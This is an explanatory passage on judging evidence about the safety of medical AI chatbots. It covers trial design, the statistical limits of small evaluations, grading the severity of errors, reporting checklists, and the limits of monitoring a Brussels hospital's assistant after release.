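The most common objection to trials is that they are too slow. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and by the time the results appeared in mid-2026, OpenAI had released several stronger models. Artsi and colleagues call this "version lag" and partly blame the time regulatory approval takes. The trial's researchers describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer versions to reason better.

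The trial itself was quick, enrolling almost 10,000 patients in twelve weeks and following each for two weeks. The journal received the paper in December 2025, more than four months after the last follow-up, and accepted it in June 2026. Most of the delay came from analysis, writing and peer review, so publishing a preprint with the first submission would have made the results public about half a year earlier. At the same rate, enrolling 40,000 patients would take almost a year.

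Platform trials are one way to keep up with new models. In an ordinary trial, the treatments are fixed at the start. A platform trial keeps enrolling patients while researchers add new treatments and drop old ones, as they did when testing drugs for COVID-19. Penda could keep a random group of officers working without AI Consult, add versions with newer models, and retire old ones. This would avoid the months needed to set up a separate trial for each version, but each version would still have to be tested on enough patients. Researchers must also compare each version's patients with others seen during the same period, because diseases and working habits change.

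Another reply is that a trial should test the whole system, not only the model. At Penda, the reduction in treatment errors was three times as large in the seven weeks after the first month as in the first month itself, although the model stayed the same. The earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves, was used in only about 60% of visits. Findings about when to interrupt clinicians and how much coaching they need should still apply after GPT-4o is replaced.

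This argument has limits, because a new model can give different advice through the same alerts. Brodeur and colleagues expected little loss of quality when they changed AMIE's model halfway through their study, but a hospital should test such a change. It can run the new model on stored records, have clinicians read the cases where its advice differs, and then run it silently for a few weeks. If the advice has changed substantially, the old trial is no longer good evidence for the new system.

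Raman and colleagues propose dividing the work in a similar way. They would use conversations from the intended setting to test whatever a better benchmark can measure, and reserve behavioural studies and trials for questions about what people do with the answers and what then happens to those people. They answer the objection that this costs too much by arguing that the early checks need only small samples and show which expensive studies are necessary. They would accept a substitute for a patient outcome if earlier research had shown that the two change together. Expert ratings of notes do not yet meet that standard, since they improved in both Kenya and Nigeria without a clear improvement in the measures closer to patients.

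Continued monitoring can catch problems that trials were too small to find, and can track a system through its updates. Hospitals don't always wait for the earlier stages to be completed. According to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), Chelsea and Westminster Hospitals in London had been using an AI tool for discharge summaries since August 2025. In March 2026, two doctors' organizations asked for more evidence of its safety before a planned national rollout.

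Penda monitored the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. This measure costs almost nothing and is available every day, but it depends on which model assigns the alerts. If Penda replaced GPT-4o with a stricter model, the rate would rise even if care stayed the same, and a more lenient model would make care appear to improve. Having physicians regularly grade a random sample of visits would reveal such a shift. To learn whether the tool changed patients' health, Penda could keep a small random group of clinicians without it or introduce it at different clinics on randomly chosen dates.

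## What a published result can say about safety in real use

In the invented paper described at the start, two clinicians wrote 30 cases and found no harmful answers when they tested a chatbot on them. A reader can learn something from such a study, but it supports much less than the paper's conclusion that the chatbot is "safe and accurate".

### Appraising the invented paper

Suppose the paper names the chatbot but gives no version or date, as many real papers do. Readers then can't tell which version was tested, and patients are probably using a different one by now. The paper also doesn't report whether the clinicians opened a new chat for each case. If they pasted all 30 into one chat, earlier cases may have influenced later answers. McKinney and colleagues suggest avoiding this by sending each question separately through the API.

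The clinicians knew each diagnosis when they wrote the case, so they probably included the symptom that gives it away. McKinney and colleagues recommend using consecutive real patients where possible, because a consecutive series includes the unclear cases that textbooks leave out. The study also gave the chatbot each case as one complete message, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot would have asked a worried patient the right questions.

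Even if real cases resembled the test cases, finding no harmful answers in 30 tests is compatible with harmful answers in up to 950 of every 10,000 uses. The limit is much higher for emergencies, which matter most. If five of the 30 were emergencies, the chatbot might still mishandle 45% of emergencies in real use.

The graders had no written definition of harm, and they already had an answer in mind for every case. Nobody else scored the answers, no doctor or search engine faced the same cases, and no patient took part. The strongest conclusion that the data support is something like this:

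Two clinicians wrote 30 short cases and put each to the chatbot once. They rated its answers 4.5 out of 5 on average and judged none of them harmful. On similar cases, they would probably judge fewer than 10% of its answers harmful.

The result is still informative, because a chatbot that gave harmful answers to a third of such cases would have had only about one chance in 190,000 of answering all 30 safely. That is a reason to pay for a larger study, but it isn't enough evidence to tell patients that they can rely on the chatbot.

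Some published evaluations draw suitably modest conclusions. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* asked five public chatbots 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common vaginal infection. It found no overall difference in safety between them, but every chatbot produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content. It concludes that the results do not establish equivalent safety, clinical effectiveness or safety in real use.

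### The direction of the likely error

Knowing about a weakness in an evaluation is more useful if you also know how it biases the result. In the table, "false reassurance" means the weakness makes the system look safer than it is, and "false alarm" means it makes the system look more dangerous than it is.

| Weakness | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy cases written by clinicians | False reassurance | The text contains facts that a patient might leave out |
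| No harmful answers in a small sample | False reassurance | The true rate can be higher than zero but not lower |
| No written definition of harm | Usually false reassurance | Graders easily overlook what an answer omits |
| Test questions in the training data | False reassurance | The model may remember the answers |
| Only the best of several models reported | False reassurance | The winner usually had some luck |
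| Cases chosen because models fail on them | False alarm | Such cases are rarer in ordinary use |
| Every unstated step counted as an error | False alarm | A doctor may take some steps for granted |
| An outdated model | Usually false alarm | Newer models are mostly better, but an update can make one worse |
| A forced choice between fixed options | Unknown | The format helps some models and hurts others |
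| Graders who know which answers came from a chatbot | Unknown | It depends on what they think of chatbots |
| No users in the study | Unknown | People ignore bad advice as well as good |
| No comparator | Unknown | The alternative may be safer or more dangerous |

One weakness in a paper may matter more than five others together, so three that make a model look safer than it is may not cancel out three that make it look less safe. In the invented paper, nearly all the weaknesses whose direction is known make the model look safer than it is.

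### How a weak study can make a system look dangerous

When harmful answers are rare, graders who are too strict can distort the result more than graders who are too lenient. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 1% of cases. Graders who miss half of the harmful answers will report a rate of 0.5%. Graders who catch them all but also mark 5% of the harmless answers as harmful will report about 6%, six times the true rate.

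The choice of cases can also inflate a failure rate. ChatGPT Health's 52% failure rate for emergencies, for example, depended on just two patients. Researchers often look for difficult cases, which is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting failure rate applies to those cases. A newspaper that quotes it as the risk to an ordinary user makes the same mistake as the invented paper, in the opposite direction.

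False alarms about a chatbot's safety can lead to harm, because people who give up a useful tool turn to something else. They might use a search engine or wait three months for a specialist, and those options have risks too.

### From a harmful answer to an injured patient

A harmful answer injures someone only if a person in the situation it concerns acts on the advice and nobody corrects the mistake in time. The injury may be trivial or fatal. Multiplying the number of harmful answers by the probabilities of these events gives the expected number of injuries. Every percentage in this example is an assumption.

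| Step | Assumed share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask a chatbot about symptoms in one month | | 1,000,000 |
| They are having an emergency | 2% | 20,000 |
| The chatbot tells them that they can wait | 5% | 1,000 |
| They follow the advice | 50% | 500 |
| Nobody, such as a relative or pharmacist, corrects it in time | 40% | 200 |
| The delay causes lasting injury | 10% | 20 |

Of the five percentages in the table, a test of the chatbot's answers can measure only the 5% error rate. Published rates vary even for that step. Draelos and colleagues, cited in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), found unsafe responses to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions, depending on which of four older models answered. If each of the five percentages could be half or twice its assumed value, the result could be anywhere from less than one injury to 640. The invented paper hardly narrows this range. Only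 five of its 30 cases are emergencies, so its data are consistent with any error rate up to 45%, which would mean up to 180 injuries if the other assumptions hold.

The chance that someone catches an error depends on who receives the answer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* measured this for clinicians. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model had commented on clinicians' notes in 2024. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians who were supposed to catch them missed more than half. The reviewers had also judged the model's guidance consistent with local guidelines in 99% of encounters, so a high score for agreement with guidelines may reveal little about harm.

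The tool also removed risks. In 118 encounters, the clinician's first version of the notes contained a risk that the final version did not. That is more than 67, but the difference doesn't measure the net effect on safety, because one wrong dose of a dangerous drug can outweigh many small improvements. A recommendation in the notes also doesn't prove that the patient received the treatment.

The chatbot did not cause all 20 injuries in the example, since some of those people would have waited anyway. Suppose that without the chatbot, 20% of the 20,000 people with an emergency would have stayed at home, and that waiting carries the same risk for everyone. The chatbot tells 95% of those 4,000 to go to hospital and half of them follow the advice, which prevents 76 injuries. Of the 16,000 who would have gone to hospital, it persuades 400 to wait, which causes 16 injuries. Overall, the chatbot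 prevents 60 injuries.

If only 2% would have stayed at home, the same calculation gives about 8 injuries prevented and 20 caused. Whether the same chatbot answers do more good than harm therefore depends on what people would otherwise have done, which the invented paper didn't examine. Bean and colleagues did make this comparison in their experiment, where people who used a model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group.

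### Grading severity on cases from real consultations

Few studies measure harm, let alone how severe it would be. Matsuoka and colleagues reviewed 247 studies and found only 23 with a measure they classed under harmful information. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) graded the severity of errors, including errors of omission, in much more detail.

Wu and colleagues started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for written advice about a patient. Physicians picked cases with enough detail and clinical importance, then changed ages, test results and other details so that nobody could recognize the patients. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants with details that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice, which makes 1,100 tasks. Results for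 versions of the same case were so similar (correlation 0.5 to 0.85) that the 1,100 tasks provide only about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. The reported confidence intervals account for this.

The team listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in total. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 1 meant that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 meant that leaving it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it as severe.

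In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was reasonable to go ahead with the infusion, more slowly and with other drugs to prevent a reaction.

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error. Omissions, such as not ordering a vital test, made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated that recommending nothing at all would be a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

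Recommending nothing can do harm only by omission, so the 37% figure means that only about 37 of the 100 cases contained an action that was vital to include. If four-fifths of the weakest system's severe errors were omissions, it missed something vital in about half of those cases. The two graders in the invented paper could easily have overlooked such omissions, because an incomplete answer can read just as well as a complete one.

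Wu and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as rates of harm in real care. Some features of the study make the systems look worse than they are. Physicians selected clinically important cases, and the model that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. That model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78), but this doesn't show whether a doctor would have understood the implied step. Other features make the systems look better than they are. The team added missing details to some cases, and the requirement for three identical verdicts moved some serious errors into a milder category. The published data don't show which effect is larger.

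The study also combines errors into a single score, in which a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. Wu and colleagues chose this weight because it produced stable rankings, not because anyone had established that severe harm is 24 times as bad. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid deaths and lasting injuries should look at the rate of severe errors instead.

In one study, the clinical tools made the fewest severe errors, but doctors in the NYU comparison preferred general-purpose models to two clinical tools. The studies tested different systems on different questions. Scores also depended on the prompt, since one that asked for complete advice raised the general-purpose models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools. Neither study shows which type of system is safer for every purpose.

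In a separate experiment, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources. But they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them, and even with its help they scored below the leading models working alone. A clinician who reviews a model's advice can therefore discard good recommendations as well as catch bad ones, and a safety estimate has to include both effects.

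### What reporting checklists can and cannot do

Readers can appraise a study this closely only if its authors describe what they did. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 32 subitems apply to every study and the rest depend on the study's design and task. Authors should report the model's version and the last date of its training, the dates of the oldest and newest texts in the test data, and how they developed their prompts. If people judged the answers, the paper should describe the judges' qualifications, their instructions and how well they agreed. Studies in health care settings should also say how relevant their measures are to the intended use.

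CHART, the checklist in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, is narrower than TRIPOD-LLM. Its 12 items and 39 subitems cover only studies of chatbots that give health advice. Studies that follow it should report all of the chatbot's responses and explain how any wrong ones differed from the reference answer. Unlike TRIPOD-LLM, it has a separate subitem for harmful, biased or misleading responses.

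The available evidence suggests that authors often omit items on these checklists. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies. None reported its prompts in full, and only one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM or any similar guideline. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine. Most explained their background and aims well, but many gave incomplete information about their data and prompts, and few shared their code. In radiology, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* reached the conclusion stated in its title. These findings show a need for the checklists, but testing whether they work would require comparing similar studies written with and without them. CHART's developers point out that reporting has improved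 in other fields after earlier guidelines.

Even perfect reporting would not change the invented paper's design or strengthen its evidence. Its authors could fill in the relevant parts of CHART by naming the version, printing all 30 cases and answers, and stating that they chose the number 30 for convenience, graded the answers themselves and found no harm. CHART and TRIPOD-LLM both come with a warning that they are not tools for judging quality.

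*Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* follows CHART and was published with the completed checklist. Its main outcome was "patient-facing safety", measured by grading chatbots' answers to standard questions about survival with lung cancer. No patients took part, and the paper states that its findings are not evidence of patient outcomes. The checklist helps readers see this limit, but a different study would be needed to measure patient outcomes.

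Raman and colleagues propose a document called a BenchmarkCard. The designers of a test list its assumptions, for instance that the model receives complete information or that its answer is the final decision. Anyone who wants to use the result then notes whether each assumption holds in their own setting. Raman and colleagues did this for the test of models alone in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. For patients using a chatbot at home, four of the five assumptions failed and the fifth held only partly. Filling in the card makes people compare the test with the intended use before they rely on the score, though it doesn't improve the test itself.

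### What a Brussels hospital had to show

A hospital can legally use a language model in patient care without first running a clinical trial. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that the Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels built into its electronic records. Clinicians can ask it to summarize a patient's history, find a test result, draft a note or suggest a diagnosis. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, a language model that the hospital runs on its own computers.

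The hospital notified Belgium's medicines agency that the assistant was an in-house device under Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. This provision lets hospitals develop and use their own devices if they meet requirements for safety, performance and quality management. Griot and colleagues put the assistant in class IIa, the second lowest of the regulation's four main risk classes. The hospital's ethics committee classified the project as a practice study, which allowed live use without a formal trial protocol.

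Before the hospital switches to a new model, it tests the model on MedQA and on its own standard tasks, then has selected clinicians try it in real work. The clinicians' trial is the more informative check because the leading models now differ little in their MedQA scores.

This route is only for devices that hospitals make for themselves, so the Brussels case doesn't show what a company must prove before it sells a similar product. The EU AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Matsuoka and colleagues describe the US Food and Drug Administration as still developing its framework for AI-based devices, with an emphasis on oversight throughout a product's life. Under the European device rules, a device's risk class depends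 on its intended use. A buyer should therefore ask what use the maker declared and look for evidence about that use, because approval of a tool that summarizes records doesn't show that it can diagnose.

### What monitoring after release can miss

Monitoring after release could in principle make up for thin evidence beforehand, but the Brussels hospital got very little feedback from one common method, letting users rate answers. During a one-month pilot, 28 physicians could rate any of the assistant's answers and add a comment. They rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. From May to October 2025, 1,028 people sent it 20,225 messages in 14,910 conversations but left only 190 ratings, for fewer than 1% of the answers.

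Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually enthusiastic and knew someone was watching. Busy clinicians also have little reason to rate an answer that is good enough. Complaints can therefore fall after release because people have stopped reporting errors, even if the error rate has stayed the same or risen.

If 1% of the answers to those 20,225 messages contained a serious error, there would be about 200 such answers. If clinicians rated these as rarely as the others, the hospital would learn of about two of them. Clinicians might report a serious error more readily than a trivial one, but only if they noticed it. Someone who asks for a summary to avoid reading 20 documents is unlikely to find out that it left out a tumour marker.

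The ratings can mislead even when people give them. In the pilot, one physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer but commented that it had described an eye operation incorrectly. A count of positive ratings would treat that answer as a success. The only answer reported as a hallucination said that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient. This was missing from the record, but the physician said it was true. Comments were more useful for finding faults in the system around the model. For example, complaints about missing pathology results led the team to an indexing problem.

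Griot and colleagues suggest regularly checking a random sample of conversations and using other models to flag suspicious answers. Random sampling would take little work. If 1% of conversations contained a serious error, a sample of 300, or about two a day over the five months, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Someone would have to compare each answer with the patient's record, since the answer alone doesn't show what was left out.

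Such checks would still cover only the assistant's answers. The hospital collected no patient outcomes during the pilot, and a delayed diagnosis may come to light a year later in another hospital, where nobody knows that an assistant summarized the record. To connect the assistant's use to patient outcomes, the first hospital would have to log which patients' care involved the assistant and follow them alongside similar patients whose care did not.
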